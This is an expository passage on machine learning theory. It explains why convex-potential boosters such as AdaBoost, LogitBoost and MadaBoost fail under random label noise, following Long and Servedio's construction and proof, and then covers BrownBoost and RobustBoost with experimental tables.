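Capping the weights makes a difference when the margins are unequal. A mislabeled email with a margin of −5 has 55 times the weight of one with a margin of −1 under AdaBoost, about 1.4 times under LogitBoost and the same weight under MadaBoost. The cap therefore keeps a few easy emails with wrong labels from dominating the training set. In Long and Servedio's experiments with 10% noise, it reduced the average training error from 33% for AdaBoost to 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, although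 a perfect vote existed.

However, the capped weight does not decrease as the margin becomes more negative. If the margin of a mislabeled email falls from −5 to −10, its LogitBoost weight stays at about 0.99 or above, and its loss rises from 5.0 to 10.0. The loss keeps growing by about one for each further unit the margin falls.

Every convex potential gives a missed example at least as much weight as a borderline one. Convexity means that the downward slope cannot get shallower as the margin falls, so the slope at any negative margin is at least as steep as the slope at zero, which the definition requires to be downward. A missed example's potential therefore grows at least linearly as its margin falls. MadaBoost, whose potential is a straight line for negative margins, gives missed examples the smallest weight that convexity allows. In a comment published with Friedman and colleagues' paper,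 Freund and Schapire argued that gentler weighting was an improvement but did not go far enough, and that it might be best to remove an example with a very large negative margin from the training set.

The rising cost matters because a booster can reduce it by making mistakes elsewhere. Suppose a training set contains ten copies of an easy spam email, one of them mislabeled as legitimate, and the vote on all ten is 10. If LogitBoost lowers this vote to 5, the cost of the mislabeled copy falls by 4.99, while the cost of the other nine rises by only 0.06 in total. Moving a correctly labeled email from a margin of 0.1 to −0.1 makes the vote on it wrong but adds only 0.1 to the cost. The total cost therefore falls even if the change does this to 49 emails.

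A booster that could set the vote on each kind of email separately would not make this trade. It would lower the vote on the easy email to about 2.2 and leave the others unchanged. But with a small, fixed set of base classifiers, the same few vote weights determine the margin of every email, so lowering one margin can push others below zero.

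## The theorem that random label noise defeats every convex potential booster

Long and Servedio's theorem shows how much damage this trade can do with only two base classifiers. Each example is a point (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and +1. The base classifiers are h₁(x) = x₁ and h₂(x) = x₂, so their outputs express confidence as well as a class. A weighted vote α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ divides the plane along a straight line through the origin.

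Long and Servedio proved that for every convex potential function φ and every noise rate η between 0 and ½, there is a data set of four examples with two properties:

- For some γ > 0, a weighted vote gives every example a normalized margin of at least γ, so the clean data is easy to boost.
- The convex potential booster for φ, trained on the same examples with labels flipped at rate η, misclassifies two of the four.

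The two base classifiers are fixed, and Long and Servedio choose the data set after the potential and the noise rate are given. One data set therefore need not defeat every booster, but any new convex potential designed to handle one bad data set will fail on another.

The training set contains the noise in its exact proportions. At 10% noise, it has 40 examples, made up of ten copies of each of the four original examples, nine with the correct label and one with the wrong label. The failure therefore does not come from an unlucky sample, and more data of the same kind would not help. The proof also gives the booster the best available base classifier in every round, but its accuracy is still 50%, when a noise-tolerant booster would need 90%.

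### The four points

All four examples have the label +1:

- The large-margin example is at (1, 0).
- Two identical examples, the penalizers, are at (γ, −γ).
- The puller is at (γ, 5γ).

A vote that uses only h₁ is right on all of them, with normalized margins of 1, γ, γ and γ. (A rule that always answers +1 would be right too, but the booster has no such base classifier. The labels also need not all be the same. The margin depends only on the label times the coordinates, so replacing a penalizer with the point (−γ, γ) and the label −1 changes nothing.)

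To see why noise gives this vote a high potential, take AdaBoost with 10% noise and γ = 0.07. Suppose first that the penalizers and the puller have flipped copies but the large-margin example does not. The potential is then lowest at a vote of about (15.7, 0), which classifies every example correctly. The penalizers and the puller each have a margin of 1.1, where nine clean copies and one flipped copy balance. The large-margin example has a margin of 15.7 and adds almost nothing to the potential.

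The noisy sample also contains one flipped copy of the large-margin example. Its margin under this vote is −15.7, so its loss is exp(15.7), more than six million. To avoid this, the booster has to keep α₁ down to about 1.3, where the penalizers and the puller have margins of only 0.09.

The booster can still lower the potential by using h₂. Each unit of vote on h₂ raises the puller's margin by 5γ and lowers each penalizer's margin by γ. While the weights are about equal, the puller's gain outweighs the two penalizers' combined loss of 2γ, so the booster keeps increasing α₂. If γ is small enough, α₂ overtakes α₁ before the gain runs out, and the vote on the penalizers, γ(α₁ − α₂), becomes negative. Long and Servedio describe this as a choice between many errors with small penalties and a few with large ones.

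### The proof

Suppose there are N clean copies of each example for every flipped one, so that η = 1/(N + 1). As before, the weight of an example with margin m is w(m) = −φ′(m). If the clean copies of an example have margin m, the flipped copy has margin −m. The clean copies pull the margin up with a total weight of N·w(m), and the flipped copy pulls it down with a weight of w(−m). The net pull is

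R(m) = N·w(m) − w(−m).

Three facts about R follow from the definition of a convex potential. It is positive at a margin of zero, where it equals (N − 1)·w(0). It never increases as m grows, because convexity means weights never increase with the margin. It eventually becomes negative, because w(m) tends to zero while w(−m) remains at least w(0).

The potential is at its lowest where its slopes in both α₁ and α₂ are zero. Because the potential is convex, any such point is a global minimum. Setting the two slopes to zero gives

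R(α₁) + 2γ·R(γ(α₁ − α₂)) + γ·R(γ(α₁ + 5α₂)) = 0

5·R(γ(α₁ + 5α₂)) = 2·R(γ(α₁ − α₂)).

The second equation balances the puller against the penalizers. The first also includes the large-margin example, whose pull is not multiplied by γ and therefore counts for much more.

Long and Servedio then look for a solution with α₂ = (1 + γ)α₁. At any such point with α₁ > 0 the penalizers have a margin of −γ²α₁, which is negative, so the vote is wrong on them. It remains to show that some γ and α₁ satisfy both equations. Writing u for γα₁ turns the second equation into

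5·R((6 + 5γ)u) = 2·R(−γu).

For any γ, some u solves this. At u = 0 the left side is 5·R(0), which is larger than the right side, 2·R(0). As u grows, the right side never falls, while the left side falls until it is negative. Both sides are continuous in u, so they must be equal at some u.

Substituting this result into the first equation gives

−R(u/γ) = 6γ·R((6 + 5γ)u).

Let γ vary, with u always set to the value that solves the other equation. When γ is close to zero, the large-margin example has a huge margin u/γ, so its flipped copy dominates and the left side is positive. The right side is close to zero because of its factor γ. As γ increases, the left side falls to −R(0), which is negative, while the right side stays positive. The two sides must therefore be equal for some γ in between, and Long and Servedio use that γ to build the data set.

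The γ found this way is always below 1/6. The equation holds only if the net pull is negative on the large-margin example and positive on the puller. Since R never increases, the large-margin example must have the larger margin, so u/γ > (6 + 5γ)u, and hence γ < 1/6. This keeps all four points inside the unit circle, which matters for the result on early stopping.

On clean data that some vote classifies perfectly, potentials such as AdaBoost's have no minimum, because scaling up the vote always lowers them further. Long and Servedio (2021) proved in *The perils of being unhinged* that a minimum always exists when the labels are noisy. Each example then appears with both labels, so as the vote grows, the potential on one of the two copies grows at least in proportion.

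### AdaBoost at 10% noise

For AdaBoost, w(m) = exp(−m), and with N = 9 the net pull is 9·exp(−m) − exp(m). Solving the equations gives γ ≈ 0.0696 and a minimum at about (1.321, 1.413). Readers can check these values by substitution, using the table.

| Example | Margin | Weight of the nine clean copies | Weight of the flipped copy | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin, (1, 0) | 1.321 | 2.40 | 3.75 | −1.35 |
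| Each penalizer, (γ, −γ) | −0.006 | 9.06 | 0.99 | 8.06 |
| Puller, (γ, 5γ) | 0.584 | 5.02 | 1.79 | 3.23 |

The first equation gives −1.35 + 0.0696 × (2 × 8.06 + 3.23), which is zero to two decimal places. In the second, 5 × 3.23 and 2 × 8.06 are both about 16.1. The flipped copy of the large-margin example has 11% of the total weight, although it is one of 40 training examples.

AdaBoost's weights equal its losses, so adding up the two weight columns, with the penalizers counted twice, gives the minimum total potential, 33.1. The best vote that uses only h₁ is about (1.34, 0). It classifies everything correctly but has a potential of 34.1. Its loss is 2.5 higher on the puller than at the minimum and 1.5 lower on the two penalizers. AdaBoost minimizes the potential, so it chooses the vote that gets half of the data wrong.

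The vote on the penalizers is only just negative because the proof uses a solution just past the line where that vote is zero. Smaller values of γ give clearer mistakes. At γ = 0.01, the minimum is near (1.13, 10.4), and the penalizers' margin is about −0.09.

### How small the margin has to be

The same equations give a cutoff for γ, the value at which α₁ = α₂ and the vote on the penalizers is exactly zero. Below the cutoff the booster gets the penalizers wrong, and above it the booster gets all four examples right. The cutoff depends on both the potential and the noise rate:

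| Noise rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | MadaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.034 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.037 |
| 30% | 0.082 | 0.079 | 0.065 |

At a noise rate of 1%, a data set with γ = 0.02 makes AdaBoost fail but not LogitBoost or MadaBoost. Capping the weights therefore helps, especially at low noise rates, because the cutoffs for LogitBoost and MadaBoost are roughly proportional to the noise rate there, while AdaBoost's falls much more slowly as the noise rate decreases. But every cutoff is above zero, so for each booster and each noise rate, some data set of this kind makes the booster fail.

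In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) found similar thresholds when they ran a booster on the same four points. Below a certain γ, its weighted votes were no better than random guessing, and this threshold tended to rise with the noise rate.

The table also shows, as Long and Servedio note, that the theorem does not rule out tolerance of noise that is small relative to γ. Malicious noise is a harsher setting, in which an adversary may replace a small share of the examples. Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, showed that a method that minimizes a convex stand-in for the error can tolerate malicious noise only up to a rate of order εγ, where ε is the target error. According to Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), does tolerate noise of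 that order. (The hinge loss is not a convex potential in the theorem's sense, since its slope jumps at z = 1.) For a target error of 5% on data with γ = 0.07, εγ is 0.35%, far below the noise rates in Dietterich's experiments.

### Why early stopping does not help

A common way to protect a booster from noise is to stop it after a few rounds. On the four points as they stand, this would work. AdaBoost uses h₁ in the first round and reaches (1.34, 0), which classifies every example correctly. In the second round it gives h₂ a vote weight of 1.41, and it misclassifies the penalizers from then on.

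Long and Servedio close this escape by rotating the data around the origin. A rotation leaves the distances and angles between points unchanged, so the potential has the same shape and its minimum rotates with the points. They choose the rotation that puts the minimum on one of the two axes, where a single base classifier can reach it. In the AdaBoost example, a clockwise rotation of about 47 degrees moves the points to these positions:

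- The large-margin example moves to (0.68, −0.73).
- The penalizers move to (−0.003, −0.098).
- The puller moves to (0.30, 0.19).

The potential now falls fastest along h₁, so AdaBoost chooses h₁ in the first round and gives it a vote weight of 1.93. The resulting classifier is at the global minimum and misclassifies the penalizers, whose first coordinate is negative. No base classifier has an edge any longer, so further rounds change nothing and accuracy stays at 50%. Long and Servedio proved that the first round goes this way for every convex potential, because at the starting point the slope toward the minimum is always steeper than the slope at right angles to it.

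The rotation reduces the smallest normalized margin from 0.070 to 0.049, because the correct vote now needs both base classifiers, with weights proportional to 0.68 and −0.73, whose absolute values add up to 1.41 instead of 1. According to the 2010 version of the proof, the rotation preserves γ, but under that version's definition of the margin it can shrink γ by a factor of up to √2. The theorem still holds, since it only needs some positive margin. The 2008 version avoids the problem by dividing by the Euclidean length of the vote vector.

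### Why a limit on the total vote does not help

Another common safeguard is to limit the sum of the absolute vote weights to some number C. This keeps every margin between −C and C, so no flipped example can have a very large loss. To defeat this safeguard, Long and Servedio use a different data set. One positive example at (2γ, −γ) has weight slightly above 1, and another at (−γ, 2γ) has weight 1. Equal votes for h₁ and h₂ classify both correctly.

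Suppose that C = 10, γ = 0.001 and the first example has a weight of 1.1. No margin can exceed 0.02 in size, and the potential is almost a straight line over that range. Raising a margin that is already positive therefore lowers the potential almost as much as correcting a mistake. Each unit of vote on h₁ raises the weighted sum of the margins by γ × (2 × 1.1 − 1), or 1.2γ, while a unit on h₂ raises it by γ × (2 − 1.1), or 0.9γ. The booster gives the whole vote to h₁, so the second example gets a vote of −0.01 and is misclassified. The error is 1/2.1, or about 48%. Choosing a first weight closer to 1 brings the error as close to 50% as desired.

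This part of the theorem depends less on noise than the rest. Noise multiplies both gains by the same factor, so the booster makes the same mistake on clean labels. The example shows that no limit chosen before seeing the data is large enough for every data set. In practice, people usually tune such a limit on held-out data. Long and Servedio suspect that choosing it from the data would not make boosting noise-tolerant either, but they leave the question open.

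### The 21-feature experiment

The proof uses base classifiers that can return any value between −1 and +1, but many boosters use classifiers that return only +1 or −1. To test such boosters, Long and Servedio designed a larger data set with the same three kinds of example. Each example has a random label, +1 or −1, and 21 features that are also +1 or −1. The features are the base classifiers.

| Kind of example | Number | Features 1–11 that match the label | Features 12–21 that match the label |
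|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1,000 | all 11 | all 10 |
| Puller | 1,000 | all 11 | none |
| Penalizer | 2,000 | 5, chosen at random | 6, chosen at random |

At least 11 of the 21 features match the label in every example, so an equal vote of all the features is always right. On pullers and penalizers, though, it wins only by 11 to 10, a normalized margin of 1/21, or about 0.048. The first eleven features are right on every large-margin example and every puller, so the booster favors them, much as it favors h₂ in the four-point example. A vote of those eleven alone gets every penalizer wrong, by 6 to 5.

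Long and Servedio flipped each label with probability 0.1, ran each booster for 100 rounds and repeated this on 100 data sets. The training errors given earlier (33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost) are averages over these data sets. Long and Servedio do not say whether they measured the error against the true labels or the flipped ones.

Two later experiments on the same design measured both. Freund used ten data sets of 800 examples and 300 rounds. AdaBoost's error was 28.1% against the flipped labels and 24.3% against the true ones, and LogitBoost's was 26.6% and 22.6%. LogitBoost had almost stopped changing after 100 rounds. It separated the large-margin examples and the pullers well but got about half of the penalizers wrong, which accounts for an error of about 25%. Freund explains that mislabeled large-margin examples and pullers have large weights, while each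 penalizer has a small weight and the penalizers differ too much from each other to move the vote in a common direction. He stresses that this is underfitting, since the booster fails on its own training data.

Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, also varied the noise rate and the margin. In their easier version, at least 13 of the 21 features match the label, which raises the normalized margin to 5/21, or about 0.24. They trained on 1,600 examples for 200 rounds and measured the error on new examples. These are the errors against the true labels:

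| Noise rate | AdaBoost, margin 1/21 | LogitBoost, margin 1/21 | AdaBoost, margin 5/21 | LogitBoost, margin 5/21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 12% | 11% |

With the narrow margin, the error is close to 25% at every noise rate. With the wide margin, 10% noise does little harm, and none to LogitBoost. This fits the cutoffs for the four points, where the same noise rate can be harmless or ruinous depending on γ.

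The errors in these experiments are below 50%, but for AdaBoost and LogitBoost this is probably due to the limited amount of data. With unlimited data, the design treats the first eleven features identically, so at the minimum they all have the same vote weight a, and the last ten all have the same weight b. The margin of every penalizer is then 2b − a. If b is more than half of a, the vote is right on all of the penalizers, and if it is less than half, the vote is wrong on all of them. Setting the slopes to zero at 10% noise gives these values:

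| Booster | a | b | Penalizer margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.089 | 0.027 | −0.03 |
| LogitBoost | 0.187 | 0.078 | −0.03 |
| MadaBoost | 0.224 | 0.142 | +0.06 |

AdaBoost and LogitBoost would thus misclassify every penalizer and have an error of 50%. In a finite sample the vote weights are uneven, and because the margins are so close to zero, this is enough to classify some penalizers correctly. MadaBoost's minimum, by contrast, classifies every example correctly, so its 27% error must come from the finite sample or from stopping after 100 rounds.

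The experiment is therefore good evidence that AdaBoost and LogitBoost also fail with ±1 base classifiers, but weaker evidence about MadaBoost. MadaBoost might fail on a similar design with a narrower margin, as it does on the four points, but Long and Servedio did not prove a general theorem for ±1 base classifiers. They say the main obstacle to proving one is the behavior of the penalizers.

### Scope of the theorem

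The theorem covers only pure descent on a potential. Long and Servedio expect the published algorithms to be just as vulnerable, but they do not prove it. The experiments support this expectation for AdaBoost.

Each condition on the potential also matters. The proof breaks down if φ does not tend to zero, because the clean copies of the large-margin example can keep pulling no matter how large its margin is, and the net pull may never turn negative. It also breaks down if φ is not convex, because the weight of a flipped example can then shrink as its margin gets worse. Mazuelas and Álvarez note that later robust boosters mostly drop one of these two conditions.

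Mansour and colleagues proved that the result also holds for a broad family of losses that penalize mistakes on positive and negative examples unequally. With enough noise and a large enough difference between the penalties, the booster can do worse than random guessing.

The theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that boosting is consistent, meaning that its error approaches the best possible one as the data grows. Peter Bartlett and Mikhail Traskin, for example, had proved this for AdaBoost with a suitable stopping time, in a setting that allows noisy labels. But their proof assumes that weighted votes over the base classifiers can achieve a potential as low as any function can, and votes over only two coordinates cannot. At 10% noise, a function that could set the vote on each of the three distinct points separately would classify all of them correctly with a margin of 1.1, for a total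 AdaBoost potential of 24 instead of 33.1.

Because of this dependence on the base classifiers, Mansour and colleagues attribute the failure to the weighted vote rather than to convexity. Long and Servedio had already noted that boosters that build branching programs, which route examples through a graph of tests, can classify all four points correctly at any noise rate below 25%.

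## BrownBoost and RobustBoost, which give up on some examples

Long and Servedio's proof relies on a convex potential, under which the loss on a mislabeled example keeps growing as its margin falls. If the loss levels off instead, the booster can barely reduce it by changing the vote to fit an example it gets badly wrong. Suppose that every mistake on the four points, at 10% noise, had a loss of 1. The vote that uses only h₁ would then have a total loss of 4, one for the flipped copy of each example, and no other vote could have a lower loss.

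But a loss like this is hard to minimize, because plain descent can fail on potentials that flatten out, even without noise. Yoav Freund's solution was to change the potential as boosting goes on. Early rounds increase the weight of misclassified examples, as AdaBoost does, and later rounds reduce the weight of those the vote is unlikely to get right.

### Boost-by-Majority

Freund first used this idea in Boost-by-Majority, which predates AdaBoost. The user chooses in advance the number of rounds T and an edge g that every base classifier must reach. Each base classifier gets one vote, so an example's margin is the number of classifiers that got it right minus the number that got it wrong.

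In *Drifting Games*, Schapire (2001) describes the algorithm as a game. Each training example is a chip on a number line, starting at zero. In every round, the booster puts a weight on each chip. An opponent playing the weak learner then moves each chip one step right for a correct classification or one step left for a wrong one. The opponent may choose any moves that keep the weighted error at or below ½ − g. After T rounds, the booster's loss is the share of chips at zero or below.

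The potential φᵣ(z) is the probability that an example with margin z and r rounds left will end up wrong, if each remaining classifier gets it right with probability ½ + g. With no rounds left, it is 1 if z is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. The booster computes the earlier values backward from there:

φᵣ(z) = (½ + g) × φᵣ₋₁(z + 1) + (½ − g) × φᵣ₋₁(z − 1).

An example's weight is how much the next vote changes its chance of ending up misclassified, φᵣ₋₁(z − 1) − φᵣ₋₁(z + 1). Hsu (2020) derives both formulas in *Boosting* by looking for the weights that limit the damage the opponent can do.

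Suppose there are five rounds and g = 0.1, so each vote is right with probability 0.6. With one round left, an example at margin 0 ends up wrong with probability 0.4, while an example at 2 is certain to end up right and one at −2 is certain to end up wrong. With two rounds left, an example at −1 moves to 0 with probability 0.6 and to −2 with probability 0.4, so its potential is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. The rest of the table is computed the same way.

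| Rounds left | Margin | Potential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.317 | 0.346 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.288 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.525 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.064 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.352 | 0.480 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.784 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.400 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Boost-by-Majority gives zero weight in the last two rounds to an example that the first three classifiers all missed, because the majority vote can no longer classify it correctly. AdaBoost, with classifiers of the same accuracy, would give that example the largest weight. In the third round, Boost-by-Majority already gives less weight to an example at −2, which both earlier classifiers missed, than to one at 0, which only one of them missed.

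If a base classifier has an edge of exactly g under these weights, the total potential stays the same, and a larger edge lowers it. After the last round the total potential equals the number of mistakes, so the share of mistakes is at most the potential at the start, which is 31.7% here. With an edge of 0.1, about 130 rounds lower this limit to 1%, whereas AdaBoost's bound requires 230. Schapire proved that the strategy is essentially the best possible. Given enough examples, the opponent can force nearly this much loss on any booster that ends in a simple majority vote.

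But the algorithm is hard to use in practice. The user has to know g before training starts, and a very accurate classifier gets the same single vote as a barely useful one.

### BrownBoost

Freund (2001), in *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm*, solved both problems by taking the limit in which each round contributes infinitesimally little. The margins then move like particles in Brownian motion, which gave BrownBoost its name. The algorithm has a total amount of time c instead of a fixed number of rounds, and each round uses up some of it. For an example with margin z, when the time left is s, the potential and the weight are

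potential = 1 − erf((z + s)/√c)

weight = exp(−(z + s)²/c).

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. The weight is a bell curve that peaks at z = −s, so it is largest for examples that are behind by exactly the time left. Examples further behind get less weight.

The user sets an error target ε, the share of training examples that the final vote may get wrong, and this determines c through ε = 1 − erf(√c). A target of 10% gives c ≈ 1.35, and a target of 1% gives c ≈ 3.3. This formula makes the average potential equal to ε at the start, and BrownBoost keeps the average constant. When time runs out, every misclassified example has a potential of at least 1, so at most a share ε of the examples is misclassified.

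The weights for a target of 10% change as follows:

| Time left | z = −3 | z = −2 | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

When no time is left, an example's weight depends only on the size of the vote, not on whether the vote is correct. Suppose ten copies of an email, one of them mislabeled, all have a vote of 1. The mislabeled copy has 68% of their combined weight when the time left is 1.0, 33% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0. At that point, the weak learner faces the true noise rate on this email.

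In each round BrownBoost has to find two numbers, the vote weight α of the new classifier and the amount of time t that the round takes. It solves two equations together:

1. Under the new margins and the new time left, the classifier just added has no edge.
2. The average potential is the same as before the round.

AdaBoost's vote weight satisfies the first condition too. The second condition determines how much time each step uses. Adding a classifier with an edge lowers the potential, and using up time raises it, because examples that are behind have less chance to recover. A more accurate classifier therefore uses more time. In the earlier example, where the first classifier misclassifies three of ten emails, a target error of 10% gives α ≈ 0.22 and t ≈ 0.045, about 3% of the total time. A first classifier with an error of 0.4 would give α ≈ 0.10 and t ≈ 0.010.

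If every round went like the first, the weight of an email that every classifier misses would rise for five rounds, to nearly four times its starting value. It would then fall, returning to near the starting value after ten rounds and dropping below 3% of it after fifteen.

AdaBoost is the special case of BrownBoost with an error target of zero, where no example is given up on. As the target shrinks, the total time c grows without limit. At the start, the weight at margin z relative to the weight at margin 0 is exp(−2z − z²/c). The z²/c term vanishes as c grows, leaving exp(−2z), which is AdaBoost's weight with the votes on half the usual scale.

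### RobustBoost

Freund changed the goal in 2009 with an algorithm called RobustBoost. His reason was a bound on test error that Schapire, Freund and colleagues proved in 1998. One term of the bound is the share of training examples with a normalized margin of θ or less, and the other shrinks as θ grows. On clean data AdaBoost can bring the first term to zero for some positive θ, but on noisy data this is usually impossible. RobustBoost instead tries to minimize the number of examples whose margin falls short of a chosen θ, no matter how far short each one falls.

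A margin goal means little if the booster can reach it by scaling up all its votes. RobustBoost prevents this by shrinking the earlier votes in every round. Its clock runs from 0 to 1, and a round that takes time t multiplies all existing vote weights by exp(−t) before adding the new classifier. A vote from the first round therefore ends with about 37% of its original weight. Freund wanted to limit the sum of the vote weights directly, but this proved difficult, so the shrinking limits the variance of the votes instead.

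The potential is again an S-shaped drop, and the algorithm solves for the vote weight and time step as BrownBoost does. The drop is wide at first and narrows over time. With Freund's settings, its width parameter falls from about 2.5 to 0.1, at which point the potential is close to a plain count of the examples below θ. The 2014 experiments by Cheamanunkul and colleagues also use a version of BrownBoost whose potential narrows in this way. In the form of BrownBoost described above, a confident mistake ends with a potential near 2 and a borderline one near 1, but in the narrowing version every mistake ends near 1.

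### Results on noisy data

Both algorithms do much better than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on Long and Servedio's 21-feature design, in which an equal vote of all features is always right. Freund ran RobustBoost on the 800-example data sets described earlier, with 10% noise and an error target of 14%. Its clean error was 5.5% with a margin goal of zero and 0.9% with a goal of 0.2, against more than 22% for AdaBoost and LogitBoost. After 100 rounds, the large-margin examples had almost no weight, whether their labels were right or wrong. The remaining weight was on the pullers and penalizers, and by round 200 RobustBoost correctly classified many of the penalizers that convex boosters misclassify.

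In the 2014 experiments, where AdaBoost and LogitBoost had clean errors of 22% to 24% on the narrow-margin data, the other two had these:

| Noise rate | BrownBoost, margin 1/21 | RobustBoost, margin 1/21 | BrownBoost, margin 5/21 | RobustBoost, margin 5/21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 20% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 9% | 12% | 4% | 3% |

At 30% noise and the narrow margin, the standard deviation across runs was about five percentage points, so the gap between BrownBoost and RobustBoost is weak evidence that either is better. The gap between these two and AdaBoost is far larger.

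These data sets were designed to make convex boosters fail, so results on other data matter more. Freund also used the simulation from Mease and Wyner, but with 2,000 training examples. With stumps and 10% noise, the clean error was 11.5% for AdaBoost, 7.1% for LogitBoost and 4.3% for RobustBoost. At 20% noise, the errors were 15.6%, 11.2% and 6.5%. Freund suggests that the gap is smaller here because the data are more symmetric, so the badly misclassified examples pull the vote less strongly in any one direction. RobustBoost's confident predictions were also reliable. At 10% noise, its clean error was 0.9% after excluding the tenth of the test examples with the closest votes.

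The advantage is smaller on real data. Cheamanunkul and colleagues trained the four boosters for 800 rounds on face detection and on Satimage, a set of satellite-image measurements. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Data | Training examples | Noise rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
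|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 21,000 | 20% | 0.9991 | 0.9992 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Face | 5,250 | 20% | 0.9983 | 0.9982 | 0.9992 | 0.9993 |
| Satimage | 4,504 | 20% | 0.9679 | 0.9699 | 0.9749 | 0.9715 |
| Satimage | 1,126 | 20% | 0.9459 | 0.9421 | 0.9607 | 0.9656 |
| Satimage | 4,504 | 0% | 0.9830 | 0.9832 | 0.9770 | 0.9757 |
| Satimage | 1,126 | 0% | 0.9764 | 0.9720 | 0.9770 | 0.9729 |

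With noise, BrownBoost and RobustBoost did better than AdaBoost and LogitBoost in every row, most clearly on the small training sets. The face task is so easy that all four algorithms were nearly perfect, and the noise there affected only the non-face images. Cheamanunkul and colleagues write that BrownBoost and RobustBoost significantly beat LogitBoost in all settings, but in their own results, LogitBoost and AdaBoost did better on the larger clean Satimage set.

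An independent test also found that BrownBoost had less of an advantage over LogitBoost. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Boosting Algorithms on Real Data Sets*, McDonald, Hand and Eckley gave wrong labels to 20% of the examples in four data sets and boosted stumps. BrownBoost had a lower test error than AdaBoost on all four, by between 0.8 and 5.7 percentage points. Its error was within a point of LogitBoost's on three data sets and higher on the fourth, at 28.0% compared with 24.7%. LogitBoost may have done well partly because its runs were short, since McDonald and colleagues stopped it after at most 20 rounds and let AdaBoost continue for up to 100.

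### Choosing the error target

The user of BrownBoost or RobustBoost has to decide how many examples the algorithm may get wrong, and a small misjudgment can be costly. Cheamanunkul and colleagues ran both algorithms on synthetic data with the target set two percentage points below or above the true noise rate. These are the training errors against the true labels:

| Noise rate | Target 2 points too low, both algorithms | Target 2 points above, BrownBoost | Target 2 points above, RobustBoost |
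|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| 20% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

At 20% noise, a target of 18% gives an error of 34%, worse than AdaBoost's 23% in the main experiment, while a target of 22% gives an error of zero. The algorithm cannot meet a target below the noise rate, because even the perfect vote disagrees with every flipped label. The time steps then shrink toward zero, and in these runs the clock stopped between 0.19 and 0.27 on a scale that ends at 1. At that stage the weights still increase over much of the range as margins fall, so the algorithm has not yet started to ignore most of the mislabeled examples. If the target is far too high, the clock runs out after a few rounds, before the vote is accurate.

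McDonald and colleagues set the target from the noise they had added, but pointed out that a real user would be very unlikely to know the noise rate. The usual remedy is to try several targets and compare the results on held-out data. The held-out labels can be noisy too, since random flips do not change which classifier looks better on average. But each trial requires running the booster until it finishes or gets stuck.

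Cheamanunkul and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. They start with a target of zero and raise it slightly only when the clock stops advancing for a few rounds or the equations have no numerical solution, then continue from the same vote. They used this method for all their results on the 21-feature, face and satellite data, so the low errors there did not depend on knowing the noise rate.

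However, the target has to cover every kind of mistake. In the 21-feature data, a perfect vote exists, so the examples with flipped labels are the only ones worth giving up on. On most real data, no vote over the base classifiers is perfect, so the right target exceeds the noise rate by an amount that nobody knows in advance. In the simulation from Mease and Wyner, where stumps can only approximate the true rule, Freund used targets of 15% and 25% for noise rates of 10% and 20%.

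### Hard examples and mislabeled examples

The deeper problem is that BrownBoost and RobustBoost weight an example using only its margin and the time left. A rare example with a correct label can have the same margin as a common one with a wrong label, and the two examples then get the same weight.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 emails are order confirmations from an online pharmacy. They are correctly labeled as legitimate, but nearly every rule about phrases classifies them as spam. Suppose also that BrownBoost has a target of 10%, and that these emails have a margin of −3 when the remaining time is 0.5. By the table above, each has a weight of about 0.01, while a borderline email has a weight of 0.83. All 50 together weigh less than one borderline email, so a rule that recognizes the pharmacy's address would gain almost no edge by correcting them. On the same vote scale, AdaBoost would give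 each of them about 400 times the weight of a borderline email, and the weak learner would soon have to find that rule. BrownBoost can misclassify all 50 and still meet its target.

This outcome is not certain, because the pharmacy emails gain weight in the early rounds, and BrownBoost learns them if the weak learner returns the address rule during those rounds. BrownBoost is more likely to learn a larger group because the group's combined weight is larger.

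The labels of similar examples often provide a clue that the margin leaves out. A spam email with a flipped label usually resembles many correctly labeled emails, while the pharmacy emails all carry the same label. The booster that Diakonikolas and colleagues designed makes some use of this. It also stops training on examples where the vote is lopsided, but it withholds them whatever their label, so that flipped labels do not become a larger share of the remaining examples. It then measures the vote's error on the withheld examples and returns them to training if the error is higher than the noise rate can explain.

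In the pharmacy case, suppose that 5% of the labels are flipped and that the booster has withheld all 1,000 emails. The error would be about 5% without the pharmacy emails but is about 9.5% with them, so training on the withheld emails resumes. A group of only five such emails would add less than half a percentage point and could go unnoticed. If an email resembles no other in the training set, a booster cannot tell whether its label is wrong, because the label is the only evidence about it.

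### The missing proof

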